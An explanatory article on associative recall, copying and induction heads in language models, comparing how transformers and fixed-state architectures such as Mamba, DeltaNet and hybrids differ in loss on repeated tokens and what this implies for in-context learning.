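# Associative Recall, Copying and Induction Heads: What They Explain About Language-Model Loss and In-Context Learning

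## Recall, copying and the two meanings of in-context learning

Language models are neural networks that estimate which token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) comes next in a text. They do this partly by finding something similar earlier in the text and repeating what followed it. An article that has mentioned a Dr Okonkwo will probably mention Dr Okonkwo again, and a model that can look back has a good chance of getting the name right. Researchers call the lookup *associative recall* and the repetition *copying*.

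Two claims about language models are based on recall and copying. The first is that recall accounts for most of the difference in quality between transformers, the dominant design, and some designs that need less computation. The second is that the small circuits that do the copying inside transformers are also the main reason models can pick up a new task from a few examples. Whether either claim holds depends on what one measures and on which of the literature's two meanings of "in-context learning" one uses.

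### Loss and perplexity

At each position, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *loss* on the token that actually comes next is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. Lower is better. If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.01 at the next, its losses are 0.69 and 4.61 nats, and the average is 2.65. The *perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss, about 14 in this example. One can read it as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

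In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its average loss was 2.40 nats, a perplexity of about 11. A drop of only 0.1 nats cuts perplexity by about a tenth, whatever the starting loss.

Average loss might improve by 0.05 nats because loss falls slightly on every token, or because it falls by a full nat on one token in twenty and stays the same on the rest. So any claim that recall explains a difference in loss is a claim about which tokens account for the difference.

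Loss also depends on how much text precedes the token being predicted. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, plotted loss by position over contexts of 1,024 tokens and found that it falls roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the position multiplies the loss by about the same factor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) works with the conditional entropy of the next token, which is the uncertainty left to a perfect predictor that sees the preceding *n* tokens. This entropy cannot rise as *n* grows, because a perfect predictor can ignore the extra text. How much real models benefit from longer context depends on their design and training. Kaplan and colleagues' largest long-context models did worse on the very first tokens than modestly sized models trained on contexts of eight tokens, which could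 use all their capacity on those positions.

### Two ways of keeping the context

Transformers use an operation called *softmax attention*. For every token, an attention head (one of many small units that run side by side in each layer) computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process position *i*, the head compares that position's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including *i*, turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

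$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The old keys and values stay in memory as they were. A name 800 tokens back is still there to look up, provided the current query matches its key. *Mamba* (2023), the paper behind one of the best-known alternatives, traces both the strength and the expense of attention to the fact that it "explicitly does not compress context at all". The expense is considerable. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, note that the memory and computation for each generated token grow in proportion to the length of the input, so that generating *n* tokens takes on the order of *n*² steps.

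A *fixed-state model* keeps a memory of constant size instead. In the family to which Mamba belongs, the state space models, the update has the form

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The state contains as many numbers after 10,000 tokens as after ten. In Mamba the coefficients depend on the input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest, but it still can't keep everything. *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (2026) observes that once the model has processed a token, any later use of that token has to go through the state. If the state did not keep "Okonkwo", the model cannot recall the name. *DART* (2026) describes the result as a bottleneck for precise long-range recall.

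Fixed-state models also have some advantages over transformers. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a blog post by one of Mamba's developers, compares attention to a database and a state space model to a brain, which cannot recite a phone book after one reading but can keep a blurry summary of a very long history. The post also reports that hybrid models, which mix the two kinds of layer, reach better perplexity than pure transformers, with the best results at between three and ten state-space layers per attention layer. The bottleneck is specific to reading the text once, from left to right. *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* describes a model that rereads selected parts of a stored record after later text has revealed what matters. This model needs a much smaller state but more computation.

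### Associative recall

In the passage "The lyrics are by Tim Rice. Critics liked the tune, but the prize for best words went to Tim", the likely next token is "Rice". Associative recall is the use of a cue, here the first name, to retrieve what appeared with it earlier, here the surname. The name pair is an example from Arora and colleagues.

Tim Rice is famous, so a model might supply his surname from its training without looking back at the context. It could get an invented surname only from the context. The problem is worse for common word pairs such as "of the", which recur in almost every document but can be predicted without it. For this reason, when Arora and colleagues count recall in real text, they leave out repeated pairs that were frequent in the training data.

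Recall is a behaviour that any architecture may show to some degree. An *induction head* is one mechanism for it, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Tim Rice" appears in a text and "Tim" appears again later, the head attends from the second "Tim" to "Rice". Good recall is therefore not by itself evidence about induction heads, and a model without attention has none, however well it recalls.

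### The two meanings

The better-known meaning of in-context learning comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. Given a prompt such as "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:", the model may continue with "lait". Its weights don't change; the examples alone specify the task. Brown and colleagues call this *few-shot learning* and typically used between 10 and 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They left open whether the model learns something new from the prompt or recognises a task from its training, and they meant "in-context learning" to cover both.

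The examples in a prompt also help in more than one way. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on six simple tasks such as antonyms, capitals and French translation, using only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples. On these questions, its accuracy was 5.5% with no examples and 39.1% with examples whose answers had been shuffled so that the pairs were wrong. So a fair part of the gain remained when the examples showed the format and the kind of answer expected but no consistent rule.

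The other meaning is simply the fall of loss at later positions, as in Kaplan and colleagues' curves. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the source of the strongest claims about induction heads, chose this meaning deliberately. It is more general and does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They also named the drawback, which is that it fails to isolate specific behaviours of interest. Their measure compares two positions. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed it the *token-loss difference*, to keep it apart from few-shot learning:

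$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A positive value means that context helps. Olsson and colleagues define their score with the opposite sign, as the 500th minus the 50th, so a reader who moves between the papers has to flip it. The size of the effect in their trained models was about 0.4 nats. If the loss at the 50th token were 3.0, it would be 2.6 at the 500th, and perplexity would drop from about 20 to about 13.5.

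Because this measure is a difference between two losses, it can stay constant while both losses fall. Olsson and colleagues found that it was roughly 0.4 nats in models of many different sizes, though they caution that taking 0.4 nats off a lower starting loss is probably harder. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, however, few-shot performance rose steeply with model size. That contrast alone is a reason to doubt that the two measures track the same ability.

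Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, propose treating few-shot learning as a narrow case of in-context learning. On their account, any sequence in which context usefully lowers the loss requires some kind of in-context learning. Examples include working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", following an instruction, and continuing a time series. This is a reasonable use of the term, but it means that a loss-based score combines all the benefits of earlier text without separating them. Earlier text can help with topic, language, style, pronouns and repeated names, and it occasionally provides a list of worked examples.

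### Extractive and abstractive tasks

Few-shot tasks also need to be divided into two kinds, because some can be solved by copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In an *extractive* task, the answer is in the prompt. After "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the model should answer "pen", the first word of the last list. In an *abstractive* task, the answer is not in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, as when it completes "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo".

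There is some evidence that the division reflects a real difference inside the models. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes an experiment that removes feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation without moving information between positions. Removing them reduced abstractive performance, but extractive performance held up even after the loss of a large share of these layers.

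The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. That same paper classifies turning "silver" into "Silver" as abstractive because the exact token is missing from the prompt, although most people would call it near-copying. Tasks with few possible answers are harder to classify. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", a prompt with five examples will usually contain the correct one, so a model can score well by repeating labels it has seen. Şahin and colleagues therefore also test their models on prompts in which no example has the same answer as the question.

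### Three claims

With these distinctions in hand, the explanations that opened the section come apart into three claims:

1. Recall explains the loss gap between architectures. Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the average gap between transformers and gated-convolution models, a cheaper design that mixes tokens through largely fixed filters, to tokens that call for recall.
2. Copying explains most of the benefit of context within one model. The quantity to explain here is the token-loss difference or something like it. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis, that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning in large transformers, is a claim of this sort by their own definition.
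3. Induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning. Here the quantity is accuracy on tasks.

The two meanings of "in-context learning" are easy to confuse. *Mamba*, for instance, cites the hypothesis that induction heads explain most of the "in-context learning abilities" of large language models, and many readers will take that phrase to include few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt treat the claim that induction heads explain few-shot learning as the prevailing view in the field.

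The invented numbers below illustrate the step from the architecture gap to the benefit of context. They show how many nats two models might gain from a long context.

| Source of the gain | Transformer | Fixed-state model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Topic, style and everything else | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Copying explains the whole gap between these two models but only a quarter of the transformer's benefit from context. Copying could also supply nearly all of that benefit and explain none of the gap, if both models copied equally well.

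Another reason not to infer few-shot learning from the benefit of context is that ordinary text contains few lists of worked examples. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer in such a list, and that some mechanism lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. Few-shot performance would improve enormously, but the average loss would fall by only 0.003 nats. A component can therefore be essential to few-shot learning and barely affect the token-loss difference, or the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt found a mismatch of this kind between the two measures when they disabled different sets of heads in trained models.

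The definitions alone do not refute the few-shot claim for abstractive tasks, even though copying cannot produce "Cairo" from a prompt that does not contain it. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis allows for a looser kind of induction, in which a head matches earlier items that are similar to the current one and promotes something similar to what followed them. A head that qualifies as an induction head because it copies random tokens might also do this. Finding out requires testing trained networks on abstractive tasks, because a good score on extractive tasks may reflect only the copying that everyone agrees these heads can do.

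## Token-by-token comparisons of loss between architectures

The claim that recall explains the loss gap between architectures comes from comparing trained models token by token. Researchers run two models over the same text, record each model's loss at every token, sort the tokens into groups, and measure how much of the gap comes from each group. They have done this with several generations of models since 2023. The share of the gap attributed to recall has ranged from 7% to 100%, and for one recent model there was no gap.

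### Where the 82% comes from

Arora and colleagues trained 17 models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile. They trained most of them on 10 billion tokens and used the same data order for all. They compared a transformer baseline mainly with three gated convolutions (H3, Hyena and RWKV) and a long convolution without gating. A convolution mixes each token with earlier ones using weights that depend only on how far back those tokens are. Gating multiplies the result by another transformation of the input, so the content of the text has some influence on the output. The best gated convolution's perplexity was 2.14 points higher than the transformer's at 70 million parameters and 0.35 points higher at 360 million.

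To find out where the difference lay, the researchers needed to identify the tokens that call for recall. No corpus comes with these labels, so they used a rule of thumb. A token is an *AR hit* if it is the second token of a pair (a bigram) that appeared earlier in the same context and at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens. The limit excludes common pairs like "of the". By this rule, 6.4% of the Pile's tokens are AR hits.

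One example is a story that mentions a bistro called the Maison Bergey and returns to it more than 700 tokens later. After the second "Maison", a transformer with about 350 million parameters predicted the beginning of "Bergey", while an RWKV model of the same size predicted "Bl".

The share of the gap that falls on AR hits is

$$\text{share} = \frac{p_H \, (\ell_H^{m} - \ell_H^{A})}{\ell^{m} - \ell^{A}}$$

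where $p_H$ is the fraction of tokens that are AR hits, $\ell_H$ is the average loss on those tokens, $\ell$ is the average loss on all tokens, *m* is the model under test and *A* is the attention baseline. The numerator is the amount by which the model's average loss would fall if it matched the transformer on AR hits and stayed the same everywhere else. Arora and colleagues work with losses here because losses average across groups of tokens and perplexities don't.

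The comparison at about 125 million parameters is between the transformer and H3, which was somewhat larger at 168 million. On AR hits, H3 had a loss of 1.91 nats and the transformer 0.77, a difference of 1.14. AR hits are 6.4% of tokens, so they contribute 1.14 × 0.064 = 0.073 nats to the difference in average loss. This is about 81% of the whole difference, which is 2.49 − 2.40 = 0.09 nats.

The published figure for this pair is 88.4%. The discrepancy seems to come from using 6.4% as the AR hits' share of tokens. A model's overall loss is the weighted average of its losses on the two groups, so the published perplexities imply that AR hits made up 7.0% of the test tokens. Using 7.0% gives 88%. On the remaining tokens, H3 was only about 0.01 nats behind.

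The nine published shares, for H3, Hyena and RWKV at three sizes each, average 81.6%, which is evidently the 82% that later papers quote. The individual shares range from 58% to 100%. The average excludes the plain long convolution, whose share was 40% at 125 million parameters.

The long convolution had the worst recall of any model in this size class. Its loss on AR hits was 2.47 nats above the transformer's, more than twice H3's deficit. Its loss was also 0.28 nats higher on all other tokens, which make up 93% of the text, so most of the overall gap came from those tokens. A model can therefore have very bad recall even when AR hits account for a low share of its overall gap.

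By contrast, Hyena at the same size was 0.84 nats worse than the transformer on AR hits and very slightly better on the remaining tokens. The formula then gives about 113%, because Hyena would have a lower overall loss than the transformer if it matched it on AR hits. Arora and colleagues cap the figure at 100%.

In their largest comparison, they trained a transformer and a Hyena model, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens. AR hits accounted for only 40.3% of the gap, the result furthest from the average of 82%. Hyena's deficit per AR hit (0.59 nats) was a little smaller than at 360 million parameters, but it had fallen 0.11 nats behind the transformer on other tokens. A single pair of runs can't establish a trend with scale, but it does mean that the 82% average describes models of up to about 360 million parameters.

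Two of the paper's other results are stronger evidence of a recall problem than the 82%, because neither depends on what else the models get wrong. A transformer with 70 million parameters reached a perplexity of 2.41 on AR hits, while the Hyena model twenty times its size reached 3.43. The gap between the transformer and the other architectures also grew as the pairs became rarer. At 350 million parameters, Hyena and RWKV were each about 1.85 points of perplexity behind the transformer on AR hits in general, but 12.0 and 13.2 points behind, respectively, on pairs that had appeared only once in training. One would expect this if the two models were relying on memorised pairs to make up for poor lookup.

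The rule for AR hits misses some cases of recall and includes some predictions that may not need it. It only catches exact repeats. In an example from the paper, a text says that an iPhone was too expensive, so the writer bought an Android phone, and it was much "cheaper". Predicting "cheaper" takes a sort of recall, but no bigram repeats. The rule also counts a repeated pair that appeared 1,000 times in training, which a large model may complete without using the context.

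### The same method with a better transformer

Many of the same researchers repeated the comparison the following year in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), again with 10 billion tokens from the Pile, and this time included Mamba. The paper gives perplexities for AR hits and for other tokens but no shares, so readers have to calculate them.

At about 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba's overall perplexity was 7.48 and the transformer's was 7.26, a difference in loss of 0.030 nats. On AR hits, their perplexities were 1.96 and 1.74, a difference of 0.119 nats. The perplexities imply that AR hits were 7.1% of tokens, so AR hits account for 0.119 × 0.071 / 0.030, or roughly 28%, of the overall difference in loss. At 360 million parameters, the same calculation gives 41%.

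The share of the perplexity gap due to recall depends on the transformer baseline as well as on the model compared with it. H3 appears in both papers at about 360 million parameters, and its share fell from 66% in 2023 to 29% in 2024, although its own results hardly changed. Its overall perplexity went from 10.38 to 10.60, and its perplexity on AR hits went from 4.81 to 4.88. The transformer's overall perplexity improved from 9.44 to 8.39, mostly on ordinary tokens, so H3's recall gap stayed about the same while the rest of its gap grew much larger. Mamba is a better model than H3, but its lower share is not by itself evidence of better recall.

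### Modern linear attention

The most detailed version of the analysis is by Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, who compared softmax attention with four recent fixed-state designs. All four are forms of *linear attention*, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with one matrix, $S$. In the simplest form, each token adds the product of its key and value to the matrix, and the model reads from it by multiplying by the query:

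$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

If the query resembles only one earlier key, the output is close to the value stored with that key. If many keys overlap, the output is a mixture of their values.

The newer designs control what stays in the matrix. Gated linear attention (GLA) lets old contents fade at a rate that depends on the input. DeltaNet corrects what the matrix would currently return for the new key before writing the new value, so that it overwrites an association instead of piling another on top. Gated DeltaNet does both:

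$$S_t = \alpha_t \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old state survives and $\beta_t$ how strongly the model overwrites. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has the same two mechanisms with a separate rate of fading for each channel of the key.

Lindqvist and Orvieto put each of these into the same surrounding network, with about 340 million parameters, and trained it on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They did not match the parameter counts exactly, since some designs need extra parameters for their update rules. They measured loss on about 16 million held-out tokens in contexts of 4,096 tokens. Only 1.7% of the held-out tokens were AR hits under Arora and colleagues' definition, which they adopted.

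The table gives the transformer's loss in nats and each linear model's difference from it. A plus sign means the linear model did worse.

| | All except AR hits | AR hits | AR hits, pair last seen 1–511 tokens back | AR hits, pair last seen 512 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 15,712,918 | 273,070 | 226,922 | 46,148 |
| Transformer's loss | 2.39 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1.45 |
| DeltaNet | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.46 |
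| GLA | +0.02 | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| KDA | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.33 |

All four models are weaker on AR hits than on other tokens, and the weakness is several times greater at long distances. The distant group contains only 17% of the AR hits but accounts for 43% to 49% of each model's total shortfall on them.

The paper doesn't report what share of the gap comes from AR hits, but its counts can be used to calculate it. For DeltaNet, AR hits contribute 273,070 × 0.18, or about 49,000 nats over the whole test set. The other tokens contribute 15,712,918 × 0.04, or about 629,000 nats. AR hits therefore account for about 7% of DeltaNet's gap.

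The same arithmetic gives 16% for GLA and 20% for Gated DeltaNet. All of these shares are calculated from rounded figures, and rounding matters a good deal when the differences are this small. A published difference of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Allowing for rounding, the share is between 6.5% and 8% for DeltaNet, between 13% and 20% for GLA, and between 14% and 33% for Gated DeltaNet. Even 33% is far below 82%.

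KDA has no meaningful AR-hit share because its average loss was lower than the transformer's, by nearly 0.02 nats. It was 0.12 nats worse on AR hits and 0.02 nats better on all other tokens. When a model has lower loss overall but higher loss on AR hits, Arora and colleagues' rule is to attribute 100% of the gap to AR hits. For KDA, that rule would attribute all of its overall advantage to poor recall.

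#### Is it recall, or just rare words?

AR hits contain many names and technical terms, and a model could do badly on them simply because it is bad at unusual words. To check this, Lindqvist and Orvieto followed individual rare tokens within each context. They recorded the loss at the first and second mentions, and split the second mentions by whether the preceding token was the same as the first time. If "Okonkwo" follows "Dr" both times, the second "Dr" is an exact cue. If it follows "Dr" first and "Professor" later, the model has to predict the name from something else.

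| Rare tokens | Count | Softmax loss | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | 35,323 | 5.79 | +0.06 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Second mention, 512 or more back, new preceding token | 3,541 | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Second mention, 512 or more back, same preceding token | 3,158 | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

At the first mention, where there is nothing to recall, the linear models were about as good as the transformer. At a distant second mention, they were slightly worse when the preceding token was new. When the preceding token was the same, they were worse by 0.52 to 0.85 nats, so the transformer gave the right token about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability. The tokens are rare in all three rows, so rarity can't explain this pattern. Only the last row has an exact cue that points to a distant earlier mention.

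This is good evidence that modern linear attention has a specific weakness in recall. It also fits with a share of only 7% to 20%, because AR hits are so rare. Across the four models, the deficits on AR hits add 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the average loss.

### Why 1.7% and not 6.4%

A fourfold difference in the number of AR hits affects the share. Lindqvist and Orvieto examined this difference in an appendix, counting AR hits in two collections of text with two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens).

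| Text | Tokenizer | AR hits | All repeated bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 2, 32,000 tokens | 1.7% | 22.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | GPT-2, 50,000 tokens | 2.4% | 19.9% |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Llama 2, 32,000 tokens | 3.8% | 40.8% |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | GPT-2, 50,000 tokens | 4.3% | 43.7% |

The rate depends more on the text than on the tokenizer. With either tokenizer, it is roughly twice as high on the Pile as on FineWeb-Edu. The Pile contains a lot of source code and scientific papers, which reuse variable names, citations and technical terms, and repeated pairs of every kind are about twice as common in it. On FineWeb-Edu, the smaller vocabulary produces more repeated pairs, but fewer that are rare enough to count.

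That still leaves a gap between 4.3% and the original 6.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto used a version of the Pile that lacks several collections of books, subtitles and web pages, which made up about a quarter of the original dataset. They suggest that the missing text, along with its effect on the estimates of how often each pair occurs, may explain the remaining gap.

The lower rate explains only part of the fall from 82%. If AR hits made up 6.4% of the text and the four linear models had the same deficits per token, the shares would be about 24% for DeltaNet instead of 7%, 43% for GLA instead of 16%, and 50% for Gated DeltaNet instead of 20%. These are still well below 82%. The remaining difference comes from the models. H3 had a deficit of 1.14 nats per AR hit at 125 million parameters, while the linear models of 2026 have deficits between 0.12 and 0.22 nats.

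### Hybrids against transformers

All of these comparisons set a transformer against a model with little or no softmax attention over the full context. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares two models that both have such attention. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and Olmo Hybrid 7B combines attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The two share a tokenizer and have closely matched training data and recipes. The hybrid is better on average, and the paper examines which tokens account for its lead.

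Li and Merrill ran both models on news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, Python code and two markup languages. For each token, they subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's, and they averaged the differences within categories such as nouns, prepositions and closing brackets.

The hybrid had lower loss on most categories of word. Its loss was 0.0384 nats lower on content words (such as nouns, main verbs and adjectives) and 0.0238 nats lower on function words (such as "the", "of" and "because"). A difference of 0.0384 nats means the hybrid gave the right token about 4% more probability. The differences are small, but they are averages over a very large number of tokens.

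Li and Merrill compared losses on tokens that complete a sequence of *n* tokens already seen in the context, for every *n* from 1 to 16. When *n* is 1, the token has merely appeared before, but by the time *n* is 10, the text is repeating a whole phrase word for word and the next token can usually be copied. The hybrid's lead fell quickly as *n* grew and was close to zero for long repeats.

Some of that decline could be a floor effect. Both models probably predict the tenth word of a repeated phrase with near certainty, and two losses close to zero can't differ by much. Li and Merrill partly dealt with this by fitting a regression that controls for each token's difficulty for the two models, its frequency, its position and its distance from the previous occurrence. Repetition still moved the loss difference in the transformer's favour, although the estimates for the longest repeats were imprecise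 because such repeats are rare.

Brackets showed a similar pattern. In all seven kinds of text, the hybrid's lead was larger on opening brackets, which start something new, than on closing brackets, which complete something the reader can already see.

The researchers then built artificial prompts that place a cue 32 to 1,024 tokens before the token it determines. One kind of prompt introduces a man and a woman with different jobs, adds filler, mentions one of the jobs again and tests whether the model prefers "he" or "she". A second links two people to different attributes and later asks which person has one of them. A third opens a bracket or tag and later tests the model's prediction of the token that closes it. The hybrid did better on the first two kinds, but the transformer had lower loss on the third at every distance. All three kinds require information from far back, so distance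 alone doesn't determine which architecture does better.

Li and Merrill hypothesize that the recurrent layers help a model keep track of a changing situation, such as who is holding the book, and that this is most useful for choosing content words. They did not trace the advantage to particular layers. They also give a mathematical reason for the smaller lead on function words. If a predictor already knows that the next token belongs to a class of *N* tokens, further information can reduce its expected loss by at most ln *N*. The bound is correct but too loose to explain much. For a class of 50 words, it is 3.9 nats, more than a hundred times the lead they measured on function words.

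A transformer and a hybrid can both copy, and the important result for the recall claim is that copying contributes almost nothing to the hybrid's advantage.

#### Equal on average, unequal at copying

Li and Merrill also scored three smaller models at successive points in their training: a transformer, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and a purely recurrent model with only Gated DeltaNet layers. Each had 1 billion parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the paper that introduced this family of models, also compared the three designs at this size on text from mathematics, code and question answering. The transformer and the purely recurrent model scored similarly, with 0.622, 0.492 and 0.933 for the transformer and 0.624, 0.485 and 0.921 for the recurrent model (lower is better).

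In Li and Merrill's average loss curves, the transformer and the purely recurrent model are about level, especially later in training. On tokens that complete a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's loss was between 0.10 and 0.20 nats higher than that of both models with attention, the transformer and the hybrid. On content words and similar categories, with repeats removed, the recurrent model had lower loss than the transformer, and the hybrid had the lowest loss of the three.

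The two effects can easily cancel. Suppose that one token in twenty completes such a repeat and that the recurrent model's loss is 0.15 nats higher on each of these tokens. This adds 0.0075 nats to its average loss. An advantage of 0.008 nats on each of the other nineteen tokens is enough to offset this, so neither effect would be visible in the average.

### Reading a share-of-gap figure

The formula for the share is easier to interpret if one writes the overall gap as the sum of its two parts:

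$$\text{share} = \frac{p_H \, \delta_H}{p_H \, \delta_H + (1 - p_H)\, \delta_O}$$

Here $\delta_H$ is the extra loss per AR hit and $\delta_O$ is the extra loss per other token. Only $\delta_H$ measures how much worse the model is at predicting AR hits. The table gives all three quantities for Arora and colleagues (2023), *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), and Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026). The shares for 2023 are as published. The other shares, and the percentages of AR hits for 2023 and 2024, were calculated from published losses or perplexities.

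| Study | Model | AR hits, % of tokens | Extra loss per AR hit | Extra loss per other token | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Long convolution, 125M | 7 | 2.47 | 0.28 | 40% |
| 2023 | H3, 125M | 7 | 1.14 | 0.01 | 88% |
| 2023 | Hyena, 125M | 7 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 100% (capped) |
| 2023 | H3, 360M | 7 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 66% |
| 2023 | Hyena, 1.4B | 11 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 40% |
| 2024 | H3, 360M | 7 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 29% |
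| 2024 | Mamba, 360M | 7 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 41% |
| 2024 | Mamba, 1.3B | 7 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 28% |
| 2026 | DeltaNet, 340M | 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7% |
| 2026 | GLA, 340M | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 16% |
| 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 2026 | KDA, 340M | 1.7 | 0.12 | −0.02 | no gap |

The share is a poor guide to how well a model recalls. The long convolution and the 360-million-parameter Mamba have almost the same share, although the long convolution loses about fifteen times as much on each AR hit. Among the 2026 models, Gated DeltaNet has the highest share but a smaller recall deficit than DeltaNet or GLA. Its share is high because it is so close to the transformer on everything else. As a rival architecture catches up on ordinary tokens, its share rises towards 100% even if its recall never changes, and eventually the share is no longer informative.

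The column of deficits per AR hit is much more consistent, with every model doing worse than the transformer on AR hits regardless of the direction of the overall gap. So the part of the claim that has held up is that models without full softmax attention are particularly weak on repeated rare pairs. The 82% figure comes from three gated convolutions from 2023, measured on repetitive text against one baseline.

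The share shows how much average loss a designer could hope to recover by fixing the AR hits alone. That was most of the gap for the 125-million-parameter H3 model in 2023, but very little of it for DeltaNet in 2026. But average loss counts every token equally, and a wrong surname or account number can matter more to a reader than slightly worse guesses at a hundred adjectives.

Knowing which tokens a gap falls on also doesn't establish what causes it. In their abstract, Arora and colleagues say that the models' ability to recall explains 82% of the gap, but the formula only establishes that 82% of it falls on tokens of a certain kind. Lindqvist and Orvieto's comparison of old and new preceding tokens makes the causal inference more reasonable, because it varies the cue while holding rarity roughly constant. Both groups went on to try a more direct test, which is to improve a model's recall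 and see whether the gap closes.

The difference in loss between two models leaves out any improvement they share. On AR hits, the loss was about 1.0 nats for KDA and 0.9 for the transformer, while on rare tokens at their first mention it was between 5.7 and 5.8 nats for both. The two groups contain different tokens, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having seen a rare word before lowers both models' loss on it by several nats.

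## How much context helps because text repeats itself

The benefit a model gets from context is much larger than the gaps between architectures. Olsson and colleagues found that loss fell by 0.4 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens, more than four times the 0.09 nats that separated H3 from its transformer baseline. How much of this benefit comes from copying depends partly on what counts as a repeat.

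### Four definitions of a repeat

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu appear earlier in their context of about 4,000 tokens. This figure includes every comma and every "the" after the first.

Şahin and colleagues applied a stricter rule, counting a token only if it completes a pair that has already appeared. This is the kind of repeat that an induction head can use. Of the 41.7 billion Pile tokens in their training data, 31.7% met the rule. The share rose to 52.5% when they also accepted pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. AR hits are the narrowest category, because the pair must also be rare in the training data.

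| What counts as a repeat | Text | Share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token has appeared before | FineWeb-Edu | about 60% | Godey and Artzi |
| It completes a pair similar to an earlier one | The Pile | 52.5% | Şahin and colleagues |
| It completes an exact earlier pair | The Pile | 31.7% | Şahin and colleagues |
| It completes a rare earlier pair (AR hit) | The Pile | 6.4% | Arora and colleagues |
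| It completes a rare earlier pair (AR hit) | FineWeb-Edu | 1.7% | Lindqvist and Orvieto |

On FineWeb-Edu alone, the share runs from 60% down to 1.7%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto's transformer had a loss of 5.79 nats on rare tokens at their first mention. When such a token came back within 511 tokens, after the same preceding token, the loss was 1.79 nats, about 4 nats lower. If every AR hit lowered the loss by that much, AR hits would lower the average loss by roughly 0.07 nats on FineWeb-Edu and 0.26 nats on the Pile. Olsson and colleagues' figure is 0.4 nats, so the FineWeb-Edu estimate is about a sixth of it and the Pile estimate nearly two thirds.

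A saving of 4 nats on every exact repeated pair in the Pile would lower average loss by 1.27 nats, about three times the 0.4 nats. The typical saving is probably far smaller, since many repeated pairs are common ones like "of the". These calculations mix different models, texts and context lengths, so they give only a sense of scale.

### Repeats without a matching cue

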